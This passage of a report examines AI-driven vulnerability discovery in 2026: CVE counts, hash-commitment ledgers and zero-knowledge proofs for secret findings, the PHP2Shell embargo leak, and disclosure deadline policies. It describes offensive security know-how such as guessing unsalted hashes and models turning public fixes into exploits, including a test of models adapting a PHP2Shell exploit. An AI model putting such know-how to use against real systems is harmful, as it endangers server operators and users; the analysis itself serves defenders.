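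AI's real contribution is almost certainly larger, because most records name no tool and fewer than half name any finder. If records without a named finder were as likely to involve AI as the others, AI would account for about 6% of the 2026 total instead of 2.6%. This estimate still assumes that everyone who used a model said so. In April 2026, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, but only 40 that credited its researchers and one that named Project Glasswing. The count can also be too high, because Lbath and colleagues include records that credit only the company running an AI system, whose staff may have found some of the flaws without it.

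It would also be wrong to credit AI with the whole increase of about 50,000 records. Six CVE-issuing organisations, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, account for two thirds of the increase, so changes in how a few organisations record flaws could have a large effect. Projects also apply different standards, and one less strict than curl might publish CVE records for many findings that curl's developers treat as ordinary bugs.

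More people were also looking. The number of different finders named in the records rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits. AI may have enabled many of them to take part, but publicity probably attracted some too. Epoch AI (2026) gives the same warning about its 21 organisations. They published about 2,500 high and critical flaws in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

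Still, AI is probably a major cause. The increase affects every type of flaw and about two thirds of the largest issuers, so a change in one organisation's practice could not explain it. Companies and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as in the previous year. Since 2019, that number had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 a year. They had always had access to this code, so they must have searched it harder, used better tools or recorded more of what they found.

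According to Lbath and colleagues, the monthly number of reported severe flaws that were at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times as high from July to October 2026 as in 2025. A more thorough search can explain this increase, but a growing amount of new code cannot, because it would mainly produce new flaws. Outside the Linux kernel, however, the researchers could determine the age of the faulty code for only 2 to 3% of the records.

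## Evidence for a finding that must stay secret

Until maintainers fix a flaw, the details that would prove it exists would also help attackers. When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it reported were still unfixed. Carlini and colleagues conceded that secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify, and published hash commitments for 15 documents. A hash commitment is a fingerprint of a secret document. Once the document is released, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that it has not changed.

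### How a hash commitment works

To commit to a document *d*, a finder picks a long random value *r*, applies a hash function *H* like the ones used in certificate checks, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*d*, *r*)

When the need for secrecy has passed, the finder publishes *d* and *r*. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and compare it with *c*.

A commitment is binding if the finder cannot later produce a different document that fits *c*. With SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, finding two documents with the same hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer can manage. A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about *d* from *c*. This depends on *r* as well as on the hash function, because without *r* anyone could hash a guess at *d* and check whether the result matches *c*.

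Suppose a finder commits, without *r*, to a single line such as "OpenSSL, memory error, high". An attacker who knows the format can list 700 important projects, 30 types of flaw and 4 severities, which gives 84,000 possible lines. A laptop can hash them all in about a second, and the attacker learns from the match where to look. If the finder had included a random 128-bit *r*, the attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ values for each line.

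This kind of guess succeeded in November 2026, when someone posted the hash of the title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) attributes the hash to the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi. But thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, and the Turkish news report *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü* name Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, who wanted to be able to prove later that he had known the title. By the next morning the security researcher Michael Debono had posted a 16-word title with the same hash, and The Block repeated the calculation. According to the Turkish report, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that AI models produced the guess. The hash let others confirm Debono's title, which would otherwise have been only a rumour. If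 Hoskinson had hashed the title together with a secret random value, nobody could have confirmed the guess, and he could still have proved later that he had known the title.

### The 15 hashes from April

The hashes in Anthropic's April post cover reports and proofs of concept, including three reports on cryptographic libraries and exploits for web browsers and operating systems. Carlini and colleagues don't mention adding a random value to each document before hashing it, but a full report or a working exploit is too long and detailed for anyone to guess and check against the hash. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

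On 17 July, the post still showed all 15 hashes and no links, so readers had no documents to check them against. A document was overdue by then only if Anthropic had reported the flaw before 4 March. If it reported the flaw on the day of the post, the document was not due until 20 August. The post does not give the reporting dates, so readers cannot work out the deadline for each hash.

Some of these flaws have probably become public in another way. One hash covers the flaw in the unnamed virtual-machine program, which is written in a language that normally prevents memory errors. Anthropic has since published a flaw in Firecracker, which fits that description. It has also published a FreeBSD flaw that may be behind two more of the hashes. One of the cryptographic reports concerned a way around certificate checks, which could be the forgery in wolfSSL or the similar flaw in Botan. Even so,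 Anthropic can open the April commitments only by publishing the exact files it hashed.

### A ledger of 7,349 hashes

On 22 May, Anthropic launched a public ledger of hash commitments, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a structured document. Anthropic says the document includes an identifier, the project, a title, the severity ratings, the technical details and the hash of any proof of concept. Fields that were unknown or left out stay empty. Once the flaw no longer needs to be secret, Anthropic normally publishes the document, and anyone can download it and recalculate the hash.

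The list of contents does not include a random value, but the identifier partly serves as one. Its last eight characters seem to come from a set of 32, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities if Anthropic chooses them at random. The document also records its creation time to the second, so an attacker who had guessed everything else correctly would still have to try about 10¹⁷ combinations for each possible day. A machine computing a billion hashes per second would take about three years to do this, which is adequate protection for most purposes. However, a thousand such machines could do it in little more than a day, and adding a proper random value would be easy.

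Four findings in wolfSSL show how much the ledger's entries differ:

| Finding | Committed | Revealed | Hashed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged certificates | 26 March | 2 June | Still secret on 1 December |
| ECCSI signature of two zeros | 5 April | 20 May | Public, but little more than a title |
| Reused IVs with ARIA-GCM | 7 May | 20 May | Public |
| Memory error, CVE-2026-12340 | 17 May | 17 August | Public |

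For the forged certificates, Anthropic has published a report but not the document behind the hash, because the document mentions other flaws that are still secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check this commitment. They can check the ECCSI commitment, but Anthropic left the description, technical details and reproduction fields of the hashed document empty. A matching hash would confirm that the title and severity rating have not changed, but it would not confirm anything in the analysis that Anthropic published with them.

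The commitment dates are also weaker evidence than they look. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger let a finding's commitment date be "proved". By November, it had dropped this claim and explained that the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. For example, Anthropic dates both the commitment and the release of the ECCSI and ARIA-GCM findings to before the ledger's launch. Outsiders therefore saw each hash at the same time as its document and learned nothing about when Anthropic had written the document.

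The memory error is a better case. If its hash was in the ledger at launch, anyone who saved a copy of the ledger at that time can show that the document existed almost three months before its release. These copies are essential because Anthropic controls the website. On 23 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle posted the totals from Anthropic's dashboard to a public mailing list, which proves that the page existed by then but does not date any particular hash. Anthropic already calculates a checksum for each version of the ledger, but publishing it on Anthropic's own website proves little about dates. Anthropic could solve the problem by sending a single hash of the whole ledger to such a mailing list with every update.

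Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) also shows a benefit of commitments. The hashed document for the memory error gives Claude's original severity rating as high, while the ledger now lists the flaw as low. Anthropic could not have quietly changed the original rating, because the document would no longer match its hash.

According to the same entry, the release came 144 days after the report to wolfSSL, nine days later than Anthropic had promised for the April documents. The true delay may have been longer. Garrity found that Anthropic updated the ledger only in large batches, with none between the launch and late August, and that the release dates do not show when the public could first see a finding. The report on forged certificates is dated 2 June but probably appeared weeks later. In June, Garrity counted ten findings still secret past Anthropic's 90-day limit.

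### What a matching hash leaves open

The file behind a hash could even be empty, as Carlini and colleagues note. Once the file is public, a match proves that the text existed when outsiders first saw the hash, but not that the flaw it describes is real. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes how wolfSSL accepted truncated authentication tags, but states that nobody had yet reproduced the flaw by running the program. The severity rating in a hashed document is also only the finder's opinion.

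A match also does not show that a model found the flaw, because a person could have written the same report. A commitment to the complete log of the search would be more useful, since the log would include the prompts and any human help, but a dishonest finder could fake a log too.

Commitments can also be used to hide wrong guesses. Suppose someone commits to 1,000 unchecked suspicions, 50 of which are correct. If they later open only those 50, they seem never to have made a mistake. They don't need to test the suspicions, because they can wait for other people to publish flaws and then open the matching commitments. To prevent this, a finder has to account for every commitment. The April post does this well, because it contains a fixed number of hashes and a promise to open all of them, so a missing document would be obvious.

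The ledger is harder to judge. Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks abandoned entries as withdrawn or duplicate. By Garrity's count in late summer, 245 of 2,736 entries, about 9%, were withdrawn. Readers can see how many commitments Anthropic will not open, which defeats the simplest version of the trick. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the ledger shows only the hash and the date, so readers cannot tell whether the entry was a false alarm, a known bug, or an edited entry. They could tell if Anthropic opened withdrawn entries once it was safe to do so, which for false alarms would be immediately.

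Most of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities are filtered out before any hash is committed to the ledger, so opening every hash would still not reveal how often the model was wrong.

### Reviewers who see the secret

A finder can instead show the details to someone the public trusts. Unlike a hash, this can establish that the finding is real, but readers have to rely on the reviewer's competence and independence.

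Anthropic did this with the paper whose title Debono guessed. It was one of four on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing the papers on 30 November. Three independent researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the main attack was possible in theory but completely impractical, because it would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, formed that weekend by more than 20 cryptographers, also concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards.

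The review gave readers good reason to believe the result before they could read the proofs. But it also meant that more people knew the secret, and people speculated for days before the papers came out. The three researchers spoke to NPR anonymously, so readers could not judge their expertise for themselves.

Reviewers can also publish totals without describing any single flaw. The security firms' 94.2% confirmation rate is much better evidence that the model's findings are usually real than the 7,349 hashes are, although Anthropic engaged the firms and publishes the figure itself. An average is weak evidence about any particular finding, and it doesn't help when there is only one discovery.

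### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a memory error, the statement could be "I know an input that makes this program write outside its memory". In outline, the proof works like this:

1. The finder names the exact version of the program and the rule that the input breaks.
2. A tool translates the program and the rule into a large system of equations. A solution describes a complete run of the program in which it breaks the rule.
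3. The finder uses the secret input to calculate a solution, and from that a proof.
4. Anyone can check the proof, but cannot work out the input or the faulty line from it.

Someone without such an input has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. Unlike a hash, the proof therefore shows that the flaw exists, without requiring anyone to trust a reviewer. It does not show who or what found the flaw, or how much harm an attacker could do beyond breaking the stated rule.

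The method has two serious drawbacks. The equations have to cover every step of the run, so creating the proof takes far more computing than running the program. The proof also has to name the program and the type of error, so an attacker with a capable model would know that a search of this program will succeed, which may be most of what they need. A finder who wants to keep even the project's name secret can't use this method. They could use a hash with a random value, which reveals nothing.

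Stating the rule is even harder for most logic flaws. Forged signatures are an exception, because someone else can choose a message and a public key, and the finder can then prove that they know a signature the library accepts.

### The announcement of 5 December 2026

The hardest case so far is a joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not harm the US post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

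The statement contains no hash. The companies could have published a hash of their full results combined with a random value, which would have revealed nothing about the results but let them prove later what they knew on 5 December. Without it, any later claim about who found what first will depend on their own records.

A zero-knowledge proof would have been less suitable. If a weakness lets someone break real keys, they can demonstrate it more simply by forging a signature for a key that others have chosen. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that if an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see that it works. A result that only speeds up an attack is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. In principle, the companies could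 prove in zero knowledge that they have such a proof, but they would have to publish the theorem, which would reveal the name of the algorithm.

The remaining source of evidence is trusted third parties, which here are governments. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which responded publicly on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency told operators of the most sensitive US systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread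 threat.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further and confirmed the result itself. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no details, but said people need not worry about their bank accounts and that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The centre kept its target dates of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest.

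This is the best public evidence that the weaknesses are real, because the centre has the expertise to judge them and does not sell AI models. It is still limited, since CNA's account does not make clear whether the centre checked the mathematics itself or relied on the Americans. Both governments had also been urging the same move to new cryptography for years, so the news helped their case.

Public statements give some clues about what the finding affects. According to the statement, the post-quantum standards are not affected, which suggests that the problem is in the older methods they are replacing. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him, and he advised people to assume that the problem affects "anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" (Gongora, *Digital security*). According to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December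 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. None of this shows which methods have a weakness or how bad it is.

### Was it right to announce so little?

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. Replacing cryptography takes years, so waiting until everyone can safely read the details would waste much of that time. The advice to adopt the new standards is sensible even if the claim is exaggerated, because they also protect against future quantum computers. People therefore need less evidence to follow the advice than to believe everything in the statement.

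The main objections to a vague warning are that it frightens people and that attackers learn from it that a search is worthwhile. It also makes it hard for organisations to decide which systems to replace first. Fear had already spread in the case of the lattice papers. Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and why it had been left to people like him to reassure owners of cryptocurrencies, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The full papers soon ended that speculation, but in December there were no papers to read. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites the news site Axios on the dilemma of warning the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

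These objections are stronger against how the companies made the announcement than against the decision to make it. Besides publishing a hash, they could have named independent cryptographers who had read the results and were free to say how serious the findings were. The statement mentions only the government. The Cryptography Incident Review Group had also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Publishing that information would show the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, without exposing a weakness.

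The NSA may want less research rather than more openness. On 6 December, AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP, and the companies appear to be continuing the work. If the report is right, the request is further evidence that the agency takes the findings seriously, but it also means the main outside judge of the claim wants to restrict the research behind it.

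## How long to keep a flaw secret, and how much to publish

An open-source project publishes its fixes with the rest of its code, so a flaw can stay secret only until the fix comes out. The usual arrangement of up to 90 days of secrecy, followed by publication, rests on four assumptions:

1. Nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.
2. The maintainers can fix it in that time.
3. The people who know about it keep quiet.
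4. Publishing the details after a fix helps users more than attackers.

In 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP put all four to the test.

### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites run on PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, each with a CVSS score of 9.2. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) gives the causes. If PHP ran out of memory while preparing the data for a request, its clean-up code could treat the half-finished data as complete (CVE-2026-109618). PHP could also keep a record after releasing the memory behind it, and a later request could then use that record (CVE-2026-109619). Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

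The maintainers had seen signs of the first flaw in 2024, while fixing problems found in an outside audit. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, nobody knew how to attack it at the time, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. The team could not agree on a fix. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which funds much of PHP's development, later admitted that work on one had repeatedly stalled for months.

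On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models. On 11 August it reported that attackers could use the problem from 2024 to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. The maintainers made the fix their top priority, but it required major changes to PHP's core and took 71 days.

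The maintainers planned to release it on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the PHP Foundation's account of the next two days with the internet company's own measurements:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its proof of concept, and copies spread |
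| About 23:00 | Advice for a few infrastructure providers may have leaked |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

One of the first people to post the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the project. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologised and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that a researcher also posted supposedly full details, with two proofs of concept, before the release.

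Amazon found that an attacker had tried to use the flaws against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the leak. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* quotes the company as saying it did not know how the attacker had obtained the information. It could have come from an earlier leak or an independent discovery.

Government bodies, hospitals and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Three weeks after the release, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts quoted in the article thought the threat had been overblown, because the flaws are hard to exploit on a real server.

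Later reports described more serious attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Check Point found attacks on its own security gateways going back to 30 October, some of which installed destructive tools. In another campaign, attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw and took full control of 25 systems, according to Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026). However, Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government body had involved PHP2Shell, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

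### Will someone else find the flaw?

In 2017, the American research organisation RAND estimated that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant rate, a flaw would have a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days, so keeping it secret for that long would carry little risk. The estimate predates the use of language models to find flaws, and it can't include cases in which the second finder also kept quiet.

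OpenSSL's advisories point to a much higher rate than 1.4% in 2026. Other people had also reported at least six (30%) of the 20 AISLE flaws that OpenSSL published that year, though few libraries attract as much attention as OpenSSL.

The Linux kernel's developers had the same experience. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* (Tom's Hardware), he blamed researchers who ran the same AI tools on the same code and reported the same bugs.

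PHP2Shell is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it seems. Three parties reported the underlying problem within 13 days, but Calif was working in an OpenAI programme with OpenAI's models. That makes it less surprising that Calif and OpenAI found the same thing on the same day, even if neither told the other. Wiz's discovery is stronger evidence, and so is the attack on 17 October if it did not result from a leak.

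The timing also suggests that an average annual rate is the wrong measure. PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years without finding a way to attack it, and then several parties found one within weeks. When a new model comes out, everyone with access to it can find much the same flaws, so the risk of rediscovery is probably highest just after a release. If a flaw had a 50% chance of rediscovery within 90 days, that chance would reach RAND's 1.4% in about two days.

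A second discovery of a flaw is harmless if the finder reports it but dangerous if the finder is an attacker, and nobody can count how often that happens. Duplicate reports are a useful warning only if attackers have similar tools. Lbath and colleagues estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by about eight months on security tests, though other evaluators report shorter gaps. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days may therefore be fairly safe if only a restricted model can find it, but it is not if a public tool found it in an afternoon.

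### Can maintainers fix it in time?

AI has not made fixes noticeably faster or slower so far. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software makers 120 days. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 cases.

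More than half of these fixes would have missed a 90-day deadline. That doesn't prove 90 days is too short, because companies that have 120 days tend to plan for 120. Google fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took only 16 to 26 days, perhaps because the bugs were simpler or easier to reproduce.

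These medians leave out flaws that nobody fixed. Lbath and colleagues give the share of reports fixed within 90 days for two automated services that report bugs in large numbers. It was 71% for OSS-Fuzz, which is built into the projects' own work, but only 26% for syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel. For most of syzbot's reports, 90 days of secrecy would have ended without a fix. Both figures are from before language models found many bugs.

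In the PHP2Shell case, the maintainers fixed the flaw 71 days after Calif reported it, which would have met a 90-day deadline. But the fix came about two years after the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The maintainers moved faster after the report because Calif had shown what an attacker could do.

### Do the people who know keep quiet?

Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* uses the PHP leak to argue for embargoes. Maintainers need time to write a fix, and companies that distribute software or filter web traffic need time to prepare, so that users are protected by the time attackers learn of the flaw. Akamai argues that companies racing to confirm or reproduce a leaked flaw gain a day of publicity while putting everyone else's customers at risk. Akamai benefits from early notice because it filters traffic, but the argument is sound. If Calif had published its report in August, attackers would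 have had 71 days to exploit the flaw before anyone could update their servers.

The PHP flaw apparently stayed secret for most of that time but leaked just before the release, when more people had to know. Even very reliable partners become a risk when there are enough of them. For example, if each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred.

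Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that the labels people use to mark such information aren't legally binding. In the same week as the PHP leak, a batch of Linux kernel bugs ended up on a public mailing list instead of the private one. In 2018, the six-month embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre collapsed six days early. These examples don't show how often embargoes fail, because the ones that hold get no attention.

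Chainguard's early release is harder to judge than an accidental leak. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that a premature fix helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Fastly also objects to filters that block an attack across a large network before the release, because anyone can learn about the flaw by testing which requests the filters stop. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had first spoken to several researchers, had made the fix available to everyone and had told the group immediately. By the time Chainguard released the fix, the video was circulating and people were already scanning for the flaws, so the embargo was protecting less than it had a day earlier. Still, attackers could study the fix for six hours before most users could install it.

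### How much can a small clue reveal?

Computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working exploit, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He says this makes embargoes less effective, so projects need to fix and release faster. An open-source project leaves many such hints, for example when a developer tests part of a fix in public or suddenly starts changing old code.

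In August 2026, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advised projects to announce only the date of a coming security release, and never the component, the symptom or the affected versions. The post that revealed the CVE numbers in October gave away the symptom and the affected versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that the post described remote takeover of servers and said the flaws went back to PHP 5, so anyone looking for them would know to search very old code.

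Later events support Madhavapeddy only in part. Tools named after the flaws appeared 13 hours after the post, but by then the video was also out. The exploits that circulated before the release did not work, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, and the first confirmed success came after the release, against a researcher's decoy servers. The clues set off a search very quickly. There is no public evidence that anyone used them to build a working attack before the fix was out, though someone probably could have with a simpler flaw.

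### Does publishing a fix help attackers more than users?

Attackers can see from a published fix where the flaw was, and language models make it easier to work out how to exploit it. Anthropic (June 2026) and Epoch AI (October 2026) reported experiments in which models built exploits from public fixes. Lbath and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that exploits can be built within hours, based on results from one AI company and on one open-weight model.

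Even with a working exploit, an AI model may fail to break into a particular website. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron gave five models an exploit for PHP2Shell and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a real website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three models with downloadable weights all failed, although one had more than 20 hours. This was one test on one website, but it may help explain why the expected wave of attacks on ordinary websites did not arrive.

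Public records do not yet show attackers exploiting flaws sooner. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. In every year from 2022 to 2026, flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record did so a median of two to five days after the record. Between 24% and 30% entered it on or before the day of the record, with no upward trend.

Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, disagrees. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he says attackers still use only 5 or 6% of flaws, but a proof of concept now appears within hours or days instead of a month or two. The catalogue can't show who is right. The data for 2026 cover only records up to mid-July, before many of the strongest models came out. The catalogue also records when CISA was sure of an attack rather than when it happened. Neither PHP flaw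 was in it on 26 October, nine days after the attempt Amazon saw. If the share of flaws that attackers use stays the same while the number of CVE records more than doubles, as it did in 2026, the number of attacked flaws will more than double too.

Users are much slower to install a fix than attackers with good tools are to exploit the flaw. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines cited by Lbath and colleagues, it took 27 days for half the machines to get the fix where updates were automatic, and 41 days where they were manual. A month after the PHP release, more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still had no fix, according to figures from the scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Many could not simply update. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations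 ran versions the project no longer supported.

Maintainers should still release a finished fix without holding it back, because users cannot protect themselves without it. But updates should be ready everywhere on the day the fix becomes public, so maintainers need to tell distributors in advance and accept some risk of a leak.

### Fixed or flexible deadlines

Google Project Zero has the best-known fixed deadline, which gives a software maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them when the deadline passes. Since July 2025, the team has also announced within a week of each report which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw. Anthropic also allows 90 days, and generally waits about 45 days after a fix before it publishes full details.

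A fixed deadline removes the need to negotiate. Maintainers know from the start when the details will come out, and a company cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely just because fixing it is inconvenient. PHP's team, for example, had no deadline and debated possible fixes for two years. An outside finder with a 90-day limit might have forced a decision in 2024, though without a known attack there might have been no report.

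Project Zero's early notice is meant to help companies that build products on other people's code, because they often learn of fixes late. But like a zero-knowledge proof, the notice names the product, so attackers learn where a search will succeed. This matters most for a small library. Attackers learn little from the name of a huge product such as Windows, which people constantly search for flaws anyway. A finder who only wants to prove they found the flaw first can instead publish a hash commitment without naming anything.

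OpenAI's policy for flaws it finds in other people's software leaves the timing open by default. After the PHP release, the company also proposed a plan for critical flaws that affect many products. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use models to look for ways around it.
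2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as distributors and hosting companies, get early notice.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers inform more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, everyone involved publishes advice and helps users to update.

Those in charge would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked, attackers used it, a public code change revealed it, or work on the fix stalled. The best argument for this flexibility is that some flaws are much harder to fix safely than others. A missing length check takes an afternoon to fix, while PHP2Shell required changes to the core of a language that most websites depend on, and a faulty fix could have broken many of them. However, the plan has no final date, and OpenAI itself asks how long such periods of secrecy should last.

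A finder can promise to publish within 90 days and still agree in advance on what would trigger earlier publication. PHP's maintainers did something similar when they reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks began. For flaws that a widely available tool can find, the limit should be much shorter than 90 days.

| Policy | Secrecy before a fix | Technical details |
|---|---|---|
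| Google Project Zero | Up to 90 days, but names the product within a week | 30 days after a timely fix, otherwise at the deadline |
| Anthropic | Up to 90 days | Usually about 45 days after the fix |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | Decided case by case |
| Linux kernel, bugs found with AI | None | Description public with the proposed fix, reproducer private |
| libxml2, from June 2025 | None | Public at once, even without a fix |

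### Linux: treat AI findings as public

The Linux kernel's developers never liked long embargoes. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allowed an embargo of up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, starting once a fix was ready. The developers already accepted public reports of bugs that anyone could find with a widely available scanning tool.

In 2026 they extended this to all bugs found with AI. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now said that anyone who had used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". According to a November revision, the finder sends the proposed fix and a description of the bug to the public mailing lists, leaving out how to exploit it. The finder sends the full report and the reproducer (the code that triggers the bug) privately to the maintainers.

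Linux kernel developers say that bugs found with AI tend to reach several researchers at once, often on the same day, so keeping one private "would protect nobody" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Fixes posted on the public lists also go through automated tests and review by other developers, which a fix sent privately to the maintainers misses until it is eventually posted (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*).

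The drawback is that attackers can read the lists too. Days or weeks can pass between a proposed fix and an update on users' machines, and leaving the exploit out of the description hides little from someone with a model that can work it out from the fix. Whether the rule protects users depends on how often attackers would have found the bug anyway. The developers are probably right about bugs that several people report on the same day.

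The rule's weakness is that it depends on how someone found a bug rather than how hard the bug is to find. A flaw that took a restricted model a thousand runs to find is much less likely to be found again than one that a free tool reports on the first attempt, but the rule treats both as public. A finder who wants an embargo can also avoid the rule by not mentioning the AI. The older exception, for bugs that anyone could find with a common tool, was narrower but more closely tied to how hard a bug was to find. However, it required developers to judge each bug, and they had too many reports to do that every time.

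### libxml2 and curl: less secrecy for different reasons

In June 2025, Nick Wellnhofer, then the maintainer of libxml2, announced that he would no longer accept embargoes. He would treat security flaws like any other bug, making them public at once and fixing them when someone had time. The case for this is mainly about fairness, since an embargo makes extra work for an unpaid volunteer and much of the benefit goes to large companies that use the library without paying for it.

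Wellnhofer's policy is more radical than the one for Linux. Linux developers want the fix and the description to appear together, so users can at least get the fix. Under Wellnhofer's policy, a serious flaw could be public for months before anyone fixed it. Users of libxml2 bear that risk, and most don't know they use the library. But an embargo doesn't protect users for long either if the maintainer has no time to fix the flaw.

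Stenberg's October 2026 proposal for curl is much more limited. He suggested handling minor flaws openly and keeping only serious ones secret. This makes sense for curl, where 14 of the 18 flaws fixed in June were low severity. An attacker gains little from a flaw that can be exploited only under several unlikely conditions, while open handling lets more people check the fix and saves the developers the work of coordination.

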